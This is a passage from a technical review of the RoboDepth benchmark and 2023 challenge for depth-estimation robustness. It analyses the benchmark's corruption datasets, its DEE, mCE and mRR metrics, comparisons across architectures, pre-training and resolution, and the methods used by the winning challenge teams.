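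654 × 15 × 4 = 39,240 images

Corrupting existing images makes a test set larger but adds no new scenes. KITTI-C still contains the 697 views that researchers had been using for years, with the same streets, camera height and gaps in the lidar measurements. It can be used to measure how a model's errors change when the image gets worse, but not how the model would do in another city.

The third dataset, KITTI-S, redraws each of the 697 images in 12 artistic styles, including oil painting, pencil drawing and stained glass, for a total of 8,364 images. Kong and colleagues produced them with AdaIN, a network that transfers the style of one picture to another. Changing the style replaces the texture of surfaces but leaves the layout of the scene roughly in place, so the dataset tests how much a model relies on texture. Monodepth2's average error is 0.365 on KITTI-S, compared with 0.256 on KITTI-C.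 Its error reaches 0.566 in the stained-glass style, perhaps because the dark lines between the panes look like the edges of objects.

### DEE, mCE and mRR

RoboDepth combines two standard measures into one depth estimation error:

DEE = (Abs Rel − δ1 + 1)/2

DEE is the average of Abs Rel and the share of pixels that exceed the 1.25 limit. On clean KITTI images, Monodepth2 has an Abs Rel of 0.115 and a δ1 of 0.877, so its DEE is (0.115 − 0.877 + 1)/2 = 0.119. The corrupted scores presumably use the same median scaling as these clean ones. If so, they don't include errors in overall scale.

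DEE can jump because δ1 has a sharp threshold. If a model placed every pixel 20% too far away, Abs Rel would be 0.20, δ1 would be 1 and DEE would be 0.10. At 26% too far, δ1 would drop to 0 and DEE would rise to 0.63. Real errors vary from pixel to pixel, which smooths the jump, but a small change in Abs Rel can still accompany a large change in DEE.

The corruption error for corruption i follows ImageNet-C. It adds up DEE over the L severity levels and divides by the same sum for a baseline model, which is Monodepth2 on KITTI-C and AdaBins on NYUDepth2-C:

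CEᵢ = Σₗ DEEᵢₗ / Σₗ DEEᵢₗ(baseline)

The mCE is the average of CEᵢ over all corruptions. Monodepth2's mCE on KITTI-C is 100% by definition. MonoViT, a transformer model, has a DEE of 0.116 in fog, compared with 0.155 for Monodepth2, so its corruption error for fog is 0.116/0.155, or about 75%.

Dividing by the baseline gives more weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well. For example, a version of Monodepth2 without ImageNet pre-training has a DEE of 0.311 in fog, which is 0.156 worse than the baseline and gives a corruption error of about 201%. In snow its DEE is 0.399, which is 0.112 better than the baseline, but its corruption error falls only to 78%. A change of 0.01 in DEE moves the corruption error by about 6.5 percentage points in fog and 2 in snow, because the baseline does better in fog.

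The second score, the mean resilience rate or mRR, compares a model with itself. It treats 1 − DEE as accuracy and measures how much of the clean accuracy remains:

RRᵢ = Σₗ (1 − DEEᵢₗ) / (L·(1 − DEE_clean))

The mRR is the average of RRᵢ over all corruptions. Monodepth2 has a clean DEE of 0.119 and an average corrupted DEE of 0.256, so its mRR is (1 − 0.256)/(1 − 0.119) = 0.744/0.881, or about 84.5%. Its RRᵢ varies widely between corruptions and is, for example, about 96% for fog and 56% for snow.

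A model can get a high mRR because it already performs poorly on clean images. The indoor models Kong and colleagues tested included several versions of SimIPU, a method for pre-training on images and lidar, and one of these versions went without the pre-training.

| Model | Clean DEE | Corrupted DEE | mRR | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBins | 0.112 | 0.238 | 85.8% | 100% |
| SimIPU without pre-training | 0.372 | 0.419 | 92.5% | 200.2% |

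SimIPU ranks as more robust than AdaBins by mRR, although its error on clean images is much higher than AdaBins's average error on corrupted ones. Its score is higher because it has little accuracy to lose when images are corrupted. A program that returned the same depth map for every image would have an mRR of 100%, however wrong that map was.

ImageNet-C's relative mCE has the same weakness, since it would favour the SimIPU model, whose error rises by only 0.047 against 0.126 for AdaBins. The ordinary mCE reveals this problem but has the opposite fault, because a model can improve its mCE just by becoming more accurate on all images, including clean ones. For someone choosing a model, the corrupted DEE is the most useful of these figures because it is the error the model would make on corrupted images. The mRR adds useful information only when the models have similar clean errors.

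### How realistic the corruptions are

Kong and colleagues conclude in their paper that the simulated corruptions are realistic enough "to a certain extent". Their conference poster, *The RoboDepth Benchmark* (2023), calls the realism "proven via pixel distributions" and presents this as a guarantee that the findings apply generally. The evidence better supports the paper's more cautious wording.

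The pixel distributions are histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. Kong and colleagues corrupted clean images from several driving datasets and compared their histograms with those of images taken in bad conditions at the same places with the same type of camera. This is a sensible way to rule out differences between cameras and cities. They judged that the histograms matched well, especially for weather and lighting.

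However, a histogram does not record where pixels are, so shuffling all the pixels of an image would destroy every depth cue and leave its histogram unchanged. Flat fog and scattering fog can also have similar histograms, even though only scattering fog hides distant cars more than near ones. A poor match would therefore be evidence against a simulation, but a good match shows only that its overall brightness is plausible.

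In the other check, Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Monodepth2 on KITTI images with simulated corruptions and tested it on nuScenes, including its night images, and on Foggy Cityscapes. The fine-tuning helped, most clearly on Foggy Cityscapes. This is better evidence than the pixel counts because it concerns depth errors, and nuScenes contains real night driving. But Foggy Cityscapes consists of clear street scenes with computed fog added, so the clearest gain shows that training on one kind of artificial fog helps a model handle another. Training on varied distortions can also help a model in general, whether or not they look real. Separating this effect from the benefit of realism would require a comparison with deliberately unrealistic distortions.

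Neither check shows whether the model with the lower error on KITTI-C also has the lower error in real fog, which is what users of a benchmark most need to know. Testing this requires many models and real bad-weather images with reliable ground truth. Kar and colleagues came somewhat closer with 3DCC. They found that the weaknesses their corruptions exposed correlated well with those exposed by slower photorealistic simulation, though both sets of images were synthetic.

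Kong and colleagues admit two further limits. The first is that RoboDepth applies one corruption at a time. On a night drive, the camera collects less light, so it needs either a longer exposure, which adds motion blur, or a higher sensitivity, which adds noise. The video link may then compress the image. A model that tolerates each corruption separately may still fail when they occur together. But testing every pair of RoboDepth's 18 corruptions at every pair of levels would take 3,825 versions of each KITTI image, or about 2.7 million images in all.

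The second is the fixed set of severity steps, which Kong and colleagues suggest replacing with a continuous scale. A scale in physical units would help even more, because an engineer can compare a visibility of 80 m in fog, but not "severity 3", with a car's stopping distance. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) describes fog for KITTI images that thickens with distance, and grades it by visibility to find the point at which detection starts to degrade.

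## What the 2023 benchmark found about 42 models

Kong and colleagues tested 32 depth models on the outdoor images of KITTI-C and 10 on the indoor images of NYUDepth2-C. The outdoor models were trained on KITTI video or stereo pairs without measured depth, and the indoor models were trained on depth-camera measurements. Kong and colleagues used the scores to give advice on architecture, pre-training, model size, resolution and training data. Their tables support some of this advice well, but other parts are based on comparisons between models that differ in several ways, and one part is based on a mislabelled row.

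Most of the scores below are mCE (lower is better), with video-trained Monodepth2 as the 100% baseline outdoors.

### Snow and noise did the most damage

One of the 32 outdoor rows is a duplicate, which leaves 31 distinct models. Their average DEE rises from 0.115 on clean images to 0.452 in snow, and to between 0.38 and 0.42 under the four kinds of random noise. Snow is the worst corruption for 18 of the 31 models, some kind of noise for 11, and defocus blur for the other two. Elastic transformation and brightness raise the average only slightly, to 0.128 and 0.131. Indoors, where the suite has no snow, noise and zoom blur cause the largest errors.

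Brightness changes may be easy for the models because their training included similar changes. Godard and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of half their training images by up to 20%, and later outdoor models often copied their training recipe, which includes nothing resembling snow or noise.

The suite does not match severity levels across corruptions, so it is more informative to compare models on the same corruption. Under defocus blur, for example, the best model has a DEE of 0.145 and the worst 0.532, although their clean errors differ by only 0.019.

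### Clean accuracy was a poor guide

Across all 31 outdoor models, those with lower clean errors tend to be more robust, with a correlation of about 0.73 between clean DEE and mCE. This contradicts Kong and colleagues, who describe the relationship as flat or even inverse and suggest that models have been over-fitted to clean test sets.

However, seven models produce most of that correlation. Three are versions of MonoViT, which do very well on both measures, and four had no pre-training and do poorly on both. Among the other 24, the correlation is only about 0.2. Their clean errors all lie between 0.096 and 0.123, while their average errors under corruption range from 0.232 to 0.334. A small improvement on clean KITTI images is therefore a weak predictor of performance on corrupted ones.

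RA-Depth, a network designed to handle changes in image resolution, is the clearest example of a model that is accurate on clean images but much less robust to corruptions. Of the 31 models, it has the second-lowest error on clean images but ranks only 22nd on mean corruption error (mCE), at 112.7%.

| Test images | Monodepth2 DEE | RA-Depth DEE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.119 | 0.096 |
| Fog | 0.155 | 0.127 |
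| Snow | 0.511 | 0.413 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.384 | 0.423 |
| Motion blur | 0.216 | 0.378 |
| Defocus blur | 0.244 | 0.499 |

RA-Depth keeps its advantage in fog and snow but has a large disadvantage under blur, possibly because its extra accuracy comes from fine detail, which blur removes. RA-Depth and DIFFNet both use HRNet, a network that preserves fine detail through all its layers, and both have about twice Monodepth2's error under defocus. But DynaDepth, which adds motion-sensor data to the training of a plain ResNet-18, has an equally high error (0.501), so HRNet can't be the whole explanation.

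### Transformers did better, with exceptions

Kong and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. They suggest this is because attention lets a transformer relate distant parts of an image directly, while a convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels step by step. If noise or snow hides the point where a car meets the road, a network might still use the rest of the street to estimate how far away the car is.

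MonoViT's results support the conclusion. It is trained on the same video as Monodepth2, at the same resolution and with ImageNet pre-training, but has a transformer-based backbone (the part of the network that extracts features). Its mCE is 79.3%, and it beats Monodepth2 on all 18 corruptions except pixelation. In snow, its DEE is 0.275, against 0.511 for Monodepth2. MonoViT also did better in a separate test on bad-weather images by Saunders (2023), with an Abs Rel of 0.148 against 0.223.

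The evidence that attention itself causes the improvement is weaker. MonoViT's decoder differs from Monodepth2's, and its backbone, MPViT, combines attention with convolution. DIFFNet, which has a convolutional backbone, beats MonoViT on eight corruptions, including darkness, frost and all four kinds of noise, but its overall score is much worse (95.0%), mainly because of blur. Lite-Mono, a family of small networks that combine convolution and attention, ranges from 90.8% to 100.3%, so its weakest member is no more robust than Monodepth2.

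The indoor results are just as mixed. DPT, a transformer, has a higher DEE than the baseline AdaBins on clean images (0.136 against 0.112) but a much lower average error under corruption (0.177 against 0.238). DepthFormer, when pre-trained on the standard version of ImageNet, has an average error of 0.237, almost the same as AdaBins, and an mCE of 106.3%. Its encoder has one transformer branch and one convolutional branch (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), so it is not a pure transformer.

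Switching convolutional backbones can matter just as much. AdaBins has an mCE of 134.7% with ResNet-50 and 100% with EfficientNet-B5. The MonoViT result is good evidence for choosing MonoViT over Monodepth2, but it does not show that transformers are always more robust than convolutional networks.

### Pre-training helped most in fog and low contrast

Most of these networks were pre-trained to classify ImageNet photographs before they learned depth. The benchmark includes four outdoor pairs in which the same network was trained with and without pre-training, a much cleaner comparison than the one between architectures. The pairs aren't perfectly matched, because Godard and colleagues gave their networks that weren't pre-trained 30 passes through the data instead of 20, to make sure they had finished learning.

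| Model and training data | ImageNet pre-training | Overall mCE | Weather and lighting | Sensor and movement | Data and processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, video | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | No | 119.8% | 146.2% | 103.3% | 109.8% |
| Monodepth2, stereo | Yes | 117.7% | 111.1% | 121.9% | 120.1% |
| | No | 129.0% | 145.6% | 110.4% | 131.0% |
| Monodepth2, video and stereo | Yes | 124.3% | 109.4% | 127.2% | 136.3% |
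| | No | 136.3% | 165.9% | 106.1% | 136.8% |
| DepthHints, stereo, high resolution | Yes | 112.0% | 98.4% | 133.8% | 103.9% |
| | No | 141.6% | 155.5% | 121.7% | 147.6% |

DepthHints is a version of Monodepth2 whose training also uses rough depths from a traditional stereo algorithm. In all four pairs, pre-training improves the overall score, with the largest gains in weather and lighting. Without pre-training, the error in fog roughly doubles in each pair, and low contrast has a similar effect. Pre-training may help here because ImageNet's photographs come from many kinds of cameras and lighting, while KITTI's daytime videos contain few hazy or washed-out scenes.

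Kong and colleagues also report that networks without pre-training cope better with movement and sensor faults. Without pre-training, the main Monodepth2 model does so only relative to its poorer clean accuracy, because its mCE for these corruptions still rises slightly, to 103.3%. In the other three pairs, the network without pre-training has the lower error outright. The advantage is most consistent for glass blur, motion blur and snow, where it appears in all four pairs.

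The indoor results seem to show an even larger effect. DepthFormer's mCE falls from 106.3% to 63.5%, the best indoor score in the benchmark, when it is pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, which has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1k. Kong and colleagues label both backbones Swin-T. But installation notes by the developer PINTO list DepthFormer's indoor configuration files as Swin-T for the version without "22k" and Swin-L for the version with it. Swin-L has about seven times as many parameters as Swin-T. Kong and colleagues used public models whenever they could, so the 63.5% may well come from Swin-L. If so, the improvement reflects both more pre-training data and a much larger network.

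### Larger networks were not consistently worse

According to the benchmark, larger models tend to be less robust because their developers tune them towards clean images. Two pairs of outdoor models support this. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raises Monodepth2's mCE from 100% to 113.4% and DynaDepth's from 110.4% to 120.0%. Defocus blur and glass blur account for more than half of Monodepth2's increase, while its two versions have the same DEE in fog.

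The Lite-Mono family shows no such trend. The copy of the results on the project's web page also includes high-resolution versions that are missing from the paper, and Kong and colleagues give the following scores there:

| Lite-Mono version | mCE at 640 × 192 pixels | mCE at 1024 × 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| Small | 100.3% | 89.9% |
| Base | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Large | 90.8% | 92.0% |

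The largest version is the most robust at the lower resolution and the least robust at the higher one, which suggests that size has no simple effect on robustness. Each score also comes from a single trained network, so a two-point difference between Tiny and Large could be chance.

If the best DepthFormer uses Swin-L, the most robust indoor model is also very large. The ResNet pairs show that adding layers can reduce robustness when the training data stay the same, in this case a few tens of thousands of KITTI frames. They provide little evidence about the far larger models later trained on millions of varied images.

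### Computation is a stand-in for other choices

Kong and colleagues found that models needing more calculations per image tended to be more robust, even though models with more parameters tended to be less so. A convolutional network reuses each parameter (a stored number) all over the image, so enlarging the image from 640 × 192 to 1024 × 320 pixels multiplies the calculations by about 2.7 without adding parameters. Attention also adds calculations, because it compares different parts of the image with one another.

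They recognise that large images and attention explain much of the pattern, since the models with many calculations per parameter have at least one of the two. MonoViT at high resolution has both. Its low error could come from the attention, the larger images or the pre-training, and the amount of computation may have no effect of its own.

The two models in each ResNet pair share an image size and training method, but the one that uses more computation is less robust. It also has more parameters, so these pairs don't isolate the effect of computation either. Still, they show that using more computation per image doesn't reliably make a model more robust.

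### The high-resolution result rests on a mislabelled row

In the main table, Monodepth2 does better at high resolution on data and processing corruptions (92.3%) but worse overall (106.1%). MonoViT does better overall at high resolution, with 75.0% against 79.3% at the lower resolution. Larger images therefore seem to help a transformer but hurt a convolutional network.

But the high-resolution Monodepth2 row appears twice, once among the models trained on video and once among those trained on video and stereo pairs. Every number is the same in both places, for all 18 corruptions. Two separately trained networks would not agree so exactly. The clean scores reported by Godard and colleagues show which label is right:

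| High-resolution Monodepth2 | Abs Rel | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on video, original paper | 0.115 | 4.701 m |
| Trained on video and stereo, original paper | 0.106 | 4.630 m |
| Both rows in RoboDepth | 0.106 | 4.631 m |

Kong and colleagues evidently tested the high-resolution Monodepth2 trained on video and stereo and listed it under both headings, so the benchmark has no result for a high-resolution version trained on video alone. The network they tested scored 106.1%, and the proper comparison is the low-resolution network also trained on video and stereo, which scored 124.3%. Higher resolution therefore improved the overall score by 18 points.

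With the label corrected, the benchmark contains nine pairs that differ in resolution. Besides the four Lite-Mono pairs, these are:

| Model and training data | mCE at 640 × 192 pixels | mCE at 1024 × 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, stereo | 117.7% | 111.5% |
| Monodepth2, video and stereo | 124.3% | 106.1% |
| DepthHints, stereo | 111.4% | 112.0% |
| MonoViT, video | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| MonoViT, video and stereo | 75.4% | 70.8% |

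Seven of the nine pairs improve at higher resolution, and the other two, DepthHints and Lite-Mono Large, get worse by little more than a point. This makes the case for high resolution stronger than the paper's table suggests. Monodepth2 and DepthHints improve mainly under noise, while their weather scores hardly change. Kong and colleagues say that higher resolution makes models about 30% better under noise. This matches the result for the stereo-trained Monodepth2, whose error under Gaussian noise falls from 0.492 to 0.343.

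Some of this gain may come from the test rather than the training. If the software adds equally strong noise to every pixel of the larger image, the same car covers 2.7 times as many pixels. Averaging over them reduces the noise by a factor of about 1.6, so the larger image is easier to read. A fairer test would corrupt one full-size image and then shrink it to each network's input size.

### Stereo training and the scale correction

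Monodepth2's mCE is 100% when it is trained on video, 117.7% on stereo pairs and 124.3% on both. Kong and colleagues conclude that training on video gives more robust models. They suggest that stereo-trained models rely on agreement between the left and right images, which corruption destroys. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because after training all these networks estimate depth from a single image, so there is no left-right agreement to destroy.

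The difference may come partly from the scoring. Godard and colleagues correct the median depth of each prediction only for video-trained networks, because stereo-trained ones learn the real scale. RoboDepth's scores on clean images closely match the originally published ones for both kinds of network, which suggests that it does the same.

Suppose noise made a video-trained network and a stereo-trained network both place everything 30% too close. The video-trained network would have its scale corrected and get a DEE of 0. Without that correction, the stereo-trained network would have an Abs Rel of 0.3 and no pixels within the 1.25 limit, so its DEE would be (0.3 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.65. Applying the median correction to all the models, or to none of them, would show how much of the gap between video-trained and stereo-trained models is real.

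Stereo training does not always hurt. Adding stereo pairs to MonoViT's training video lowers its mCE from 79.3% to 75.4%, even though the usual scoring rule would put the stereo version at a disadvantage. The mCE of CADepth, another network with attention modules, rises from 110.1% to 118.3%. But Kong and colleagues list a ResNet-50 backbone for one version of CADepth and a ResNet-18 for the other, so the increase can't be attributed to stereo training alone.

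In the benchmark, self-supervised models were less sensitive to lighting changes and motion blur than supervised ones. But all the self-supervised models were tested on street scenes and all the supervised ones on indoor scenes. The cameras, depth ranges, backbones and number of severity levels also differed, so the results cannot show which kind of training is more robust.

### Training on one corruption

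Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned Monodepth2 on one corruption at a time and tested each version on the others. Each version usually improved on the corruption it was trained on, but training on severe weather or movement corruptions often gave poor results on the other types and could reduce overall robustness.

A network can learn what a particular corruption looks like without becoming more tolerant of damage in general, and something that helps against one corruption can easily hurt against another. Noise adds fine speckle, and a network can reduce its effect by averaging neighbouring pixels. Blur has already averaged those pixels, so averaging them again loses even more of the edges.

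A developer who adds artificial snow to the training images should also test on blur, noise and clean images, because results on those may get worse even as the snow score improves. The experiment used one network and one corruption at a time, so it does not show whether training on a mixture of corruptions has the same drawback.

### Stylised images and the reliance on texture

All 24 models with published scores have a higher average error on the stylised street scenes of KITTI-S than on KITTI-C. Kong and colleagues attribute this mainly to the loss of texture on objects such as cars and buildings. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's earlier finding that painting each object in a flat colour roughly doubled MonoDepth's error.

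Models with attention again do best. MonoViT has an average DEE of 0.238 and Lite-Mono Tiny 0.280, compared with 0.365 for Monodepth2. Style transfer also changes colours and contrast and adds false edges, so the high errors do not come from texture alone.

The effect of pre-training on these images is less clear than the paper claims. Kong and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes convolutional networks rely more on shape, and they offer severe errors on stylised images as further evidence. But a network that relied on shape should be less affected by a change of texture. In a 2019 paper that Kong and colleagues cite, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

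Nor do the scores favour either side. With video training, pre-trained Monodepth2 does slightly better than the version without pre-training (0.365 against 0.378). With stereo training it does slightly worse (0.456 against 0.427), and the same is true with both (0.414 against 0.403). These averages hide large differences between styles:

| Monodepth2 training data | Ink painting, pre-trained | Ink painting, not pre-trained | Sketch, pre-trained | Sketch, not pre-trained |
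|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.351 | 0.589 | 0.416 | 0.288 |
| Stereo | 0.329 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.316 |
| Video and stereo | 0.275 | 0.510 | 0.459 | 0.321 |

Pre-training helps a great deal with ink paintings and hurts with sketches, whichever data the network learned from. Similarly, on KITTI-C, pre-training helped in fog and hurt in snow. Perhaps pre-training makes networks more robust to changes in contrast but more sensitive to extra lines and flecks. The benchmark does not test this directly, but the results fit this explanation better than they fit a general preference for shape or texture.

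### What a comparison of published models can establish

The tables are useful for choosing among these 42 networks. They show, for example, that MonoViT handles KITTI-C better than Monodepth2. Explaining the difference is harder because published models usually differ in several ways at once. Kong and colleagues say on their poster that they used common settings, including backbones, to keep the comparison fair. But the outdoor models they list have different backbones (including ResNet-18, ResNet-50, HRNet and MPViT), resolutions and training data.

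Many of the 42 models also share a method, so they are not independent cases. The 31 distinct outdoor models come from 14 methods, and nine of these models are versions of Monodepth2. The 10 indoor models come from five methods. A trend across all the models can therefore reflect the habits of a few research groups, such as giving large images to networks that already have attention.

Pairs of models that differ in only one respect provide much better evidence. On this evidence, the benefit of ImageNet pre-training in fog is the benchmark's best-supported design finding, because it is large and appears in all four pairs. The finding about higher resolution is reasonably well supported once the mislabelled row is corrected. The conclusions about size and stereo training vary too much between networks to serve as general rules.

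A controlled experiment could separate these effects by training two backbones with and without pre-training, at two resolutions, and with and without stereo pairs, which makes 16 combinations. Training each combination three times would also show how much scores vary by chance. Godard and colleagues trained Monodepth2 on video in 12 hours on one graphics card, so 48 such runs would take 24 days on that card. Training transformers or using larger images would take longer, but the runs could be split across several cards.

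## Augmentation, consistency training and image restoration: the 2023 challenge and its successors

In January 2023 the RoboDepth team opened a five-month competition to find methods that withstand corruption better than the published models did. *The RoboDepth Challenge* (Kong, Niu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 226 teams registered and 66 of them made 1,137 valid submissions. The outdoor track ranked self-supervised models trained on KITTI by Abs Rel on corrupted images. The indoor track ranked supervised models trained on NYU Depth V2 by δ1.

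### The two rules

Teams could train their depth models only on the official training images of their track. They could not train with any of the 18 test corruptions or the basic operations that make them up. The organisers checked the submitted code by hand.

Because the competition bans training on the test corruptions, a network scores well only if training on other alterations helps it handle corruptions it hasn't seen. RoboDepth's single-corruption fine-tuning had already suggested that training on one kind of corruption does not necessarily help with others. The ban brings the competition closer to real driving, where nobody can list in advance everything that might degrade a camera image.

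In practice, both rules had gaps. Many entries started from networks that other researchers had pre-trained on much larger image collections, and some used operations similar to the forbidden ones.

### How IRUDepth won the outdoor track

IRUDepth came from Ruijie Zhu, Ziyang Song and two colleagues, and follows the design of MonoViT. For each training image I, the program does the following:

1. It runs I through three chains of randomly chosen operations, which gives three altered copies C₁, C₂ and C₃. The operations come from AugMix and AutoAugment, two augmentation recipes from image recognition.
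2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, and blends the copies with them.
3. It draws a random share m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, and blends the result with the clean image: I_aug = m·I + (1 − m)·(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃).
4. It repeats the procedure to get a second altered image.
5. It estimates depth for the clean image and both altered ones, and penalises disagreement between the three depth maps.

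With m = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the clean image makes up 40% of the blend and the three copies make up 30%, 18% and 12%. The images vary widely, but the original scene usually stays visible.

Call the three depth maps D, D₁ and D₂. The consistency loss is

L_mix = ⅓·[KL(D‖D_mix) + KL(D₁‖D_mix) + KL(D₂‖D_mix)], with D_mix = (D + D₁ + D₂)/3

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P·log(P/Q), which measures how far P is from Q. The average KL divergence from the mean is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose the network estimates a pixel's depth as 20 m in the clean image and the first altered one, but as 32 m in the second. The mean is 24 m, and the pixel adds (20·ln(20/24) + 20·ln(20/24) + 32·ln(32/24))/3, or about 0.64, to the loss. If all three estimates agreed, the pixel would add nothing.

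IRUDepth keeps Monodepth2's photometric loss alongside its consistency loss, because a network that returned the same depth map for every image would have a consistency loss of zero but would be penalized by the photometric loss.

The ablation shows how much each part contributed on the competition's test images:

| Network and training | Abs Rel | δ1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, the official baseline | 0.221 | 0.654 |
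| IRUDepth's backbone alone | 0.170 | 0.753 |
| With altered images | 0.146 | 0.806 |
| With altered images and consistency loss | 0.121 | 0.861 |

About half of the total improvement came from the backbone. Its size hardly mattered, since a smaller version with the full method scored 0.123. The last step, which improved the score from 0.146 to 0.121, added the consistency loss but also brought back the clean images that the run with altered images only had left out, so the gain is not due to the loss alone.

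To obey the ban, the team removed the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and cutout operations and used no noise or blur. Some other AugMix operations still resemble RoboDepth's corruptions. AugMix normally includes posterising, which stores colours with fewer bits, much like RoboDepth's colour quantization, and posterising is not on the team's list of removals. AugMix also shifts and rotates images. Blending a shifted copy with the original doubles every edge, an effect similar to RoboDepth's zoom blur, which averages enlarged copies.

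### Masking, adversarial noise and swapped textures

The top nine outdoor teams scored between 0.121 and 0.126. Their order means little, because two teams that tested the small version of MonoViT unchanged got 0.172 and 0.160, a wider gap than the one across the top nine. Several teams also chose their settings by comparing scores on the competition's own test images, which probably makes all of the results look slightly better than they should.

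The second-placed team, USTC-IAT-United, used a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. Its reconstructions are slightly blurred and distorted. The team blended each training image with its reconstruction. The error was lowest, at 0.123, when the reconstruction made up 30% of the blend, and was 0.137 at 90%.

The third-placed team, YYQ, trained a small noise generator against the depth network. The generator adds noise of limited strength that makes the photometric loss as large as possible, while the depth network learns to make the loss small in spite of the noise:

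min over θ, max over φ, of L(f_θ(x + δ_φ))

Here θ and φ are the parameters of the depth network and the generator. Half of each training batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions of it, so that the depth network stays robust to the earlier noise. This lowered the error of the small MonoViT from 0.160 to 0.135 without harming accuracy on clean images. That is a 16% improvement from adversarial training alone. The 23% improvement the team advertises corresponds to its final score of 0.123, which also needed an ensemble, an average over several trained networks. Four of the 18 test corruptions are random noise, so this method also trained the network on corruptions similar to some of those in the test.

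A prize-winning team called Ensemble cut MonoViT's error from 0.172 to 0.140 by training it on images whose Fourier amplitudes had been replaced with those of other images. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, where the amplitudes give each pattern's strength and the phases give its position. Replacing the amplitudes while keeping the phases changes texture and style but leaves most shapes in place.

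The team then replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features using statistics gathered during training, with instance normalisation, which recalculates them for each image. The error fell to 0.129. This makes sense because a fogged or darkened image has different statistics from the clean training images, and instance normalisation removes part of that difference.

Ensembles gave smaller but consistent gains. YYQ's small model improved from 0.135 to 0.127 and its larger one from 0.130 to 0.126. Combining the two gave 0.123. Kong and colleagues note that running several networks for each image may be unreasonable in a vehicle.

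### Learning structure without altered images

The Scent-Depth team trained its depth network so that relations between its features matched those in a large object-recognition network, without altering the training images. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another. The team reasoned that corruption destroys fine texture before it destroys the outlines and arrangement of objects.

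Distillation cut Monodepth2's error from 0.221 to 0.156, a larger gain than IRUDepth got from changing the backbone. With MonoViT the method reached 0.148, and an ensemble reached 0.137. These errors are well above the leaders', but they are the competition's clearest evidence of transfer, because the depth network was trained only on raw KITTI images. The large network had been trained on many other images, some of which may have been blurred or noisy.

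A structure-centred distillation method from 2024 develops the same idea. It separates the colour of a surface from the light falling on it, so that the depth network relies less on local texture, and it trains the network to keep depth consistent with the layout of objects. The method is meant for models trained on clear images, so its gains under corruption should also come from transfer rather than from training on simulated corruptions.

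### Restoring the image before estimating depth

A system can clean up the image before estimating depth, rather than make the depth network more tolerant. USTC-IAT-United passed every test image through Restormer, a transformer that its developers had trained to remove rain, noise and blur. The team credits restoration with part of its final score of 0.123, but the best result in its comparison of blending ratios is also 0.123, so the outdoor results do not show how much restoration added.

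The indoor results do. Two models, AiT and MIM-Depth, ran with and without restoration, and the scores below are δ1.

| Processing before depth estimation | AiT | MIM-Depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.903 | 0.887 |
| Restormer | 0.921 | 0.924 |
| Restormer and SwinIR | 0.922 | 0.929 |

SwinIR, a network that sharpens low-resolution and compressed images, helped very little. Restormer helped more and brought the weaker model slightly ahead of the stronger one.

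However, these gains provide little evidence of robustness to unseen corruptions. The depth networks had not been trained on noise or blur, but Restormer had, so the complete system included training on some of the main corruptions in the test. The indoor team also sorted the test images by type of noise and blur before choosing how to repair them. A robot would have to sort images by itself, and a mistake could lead it to sharpen noise or smooth an already blurred image.

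### Indoors, the starting model mattered most

The indoor baseline, DepthFormer, had a δ1 of 0.655, and the winning team, USTCxNetEaseFuxi, reached 0.940. Most of that improvement came from starting with a better model:

| Step | δ1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DepthFormer baseline | 0.655 | – |
| AiT, without further changes | 0.903 | 0.248 |
| Restormer and SwinIR | 0.922 | 0.019 |
| Combination with MIM-Depth | 0.940 | 0.018 |

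Replacing DepthFormer with AiT accounts for 87% of the gain. The team's two augmentations, masked-image mixing and CutFlip, did not improve AiT. MIM-Depth did benefit, and masked-image mixing raised its δ1 from 0.887 to 0.915. CutFlip cuts an image at a random height and swaps the upper and lower parts, so that the network can't rely too heavily on vertical position.

Part of the 0.248 may still be due to a robustness technique, because some of these models have masking built in. The third-placed team, GANCV, trained MIM-Depth with and without square patches hiding 10% of each training image. The model's δ1 was 0.883 with masking and 0.794 without. Both versions had the same large backbone, so backbone and pre-training cannot explain this difference. To estimate depth behind the patches, a network has to use the rest of the scene, which should also help when noise or frost hides part of it.

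The baseline was also unusually weak. Another prize-winning team, AIIA-RDepth, started from a version of DepthFormer that already scored 0.827, perhaps the one pre-trained on more images. Hiding patches of the training images and altering their fine detail then raised the score to 0.861.

The second-placed entry, RDDepth, scored 0.928 with features from Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. RDDepth adds no noise and runs a single step only to extract features, although the competition report lists it under diffusion-based noise suppression. RDDepth also trains with AugMix. VPD, the model it builds on, scored 0.743 in the winning team's tests, so diffusion features do not seem to be robust on their own. RDDepth's team published no ablation to show what accounts for the difference.

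GANCV also randomly changed the brightness of its training images, although brightness is one of the 18 test corruptions. This change and a similar adjustment called gamma together raised AiT's δ1 from 0.871 to 0.891. The team says it followed the rules.

### Robust-Depth: rebuilding the clean frame

The competition's ban did not apply to outside researchers. In *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Saunders, Vogiatzis and Manso (2023) wanted to train on artificial bad weather, although earlier attempts had found that this made self-supervised models worse. Supervised training can pair an altered image with its clean depth label, but self-supervised training uses the neighbouring frames as the label, so altering the video damages the label too. For example, rain streaks drawn separately on each frame have no true match in the next one.

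Robust-Depth solves this by estimating depth from the altered image and then using that depth to rebuild the clean frame from its clean neighbours. The camera motion also comes from the clean frames. The photometric loss becomes

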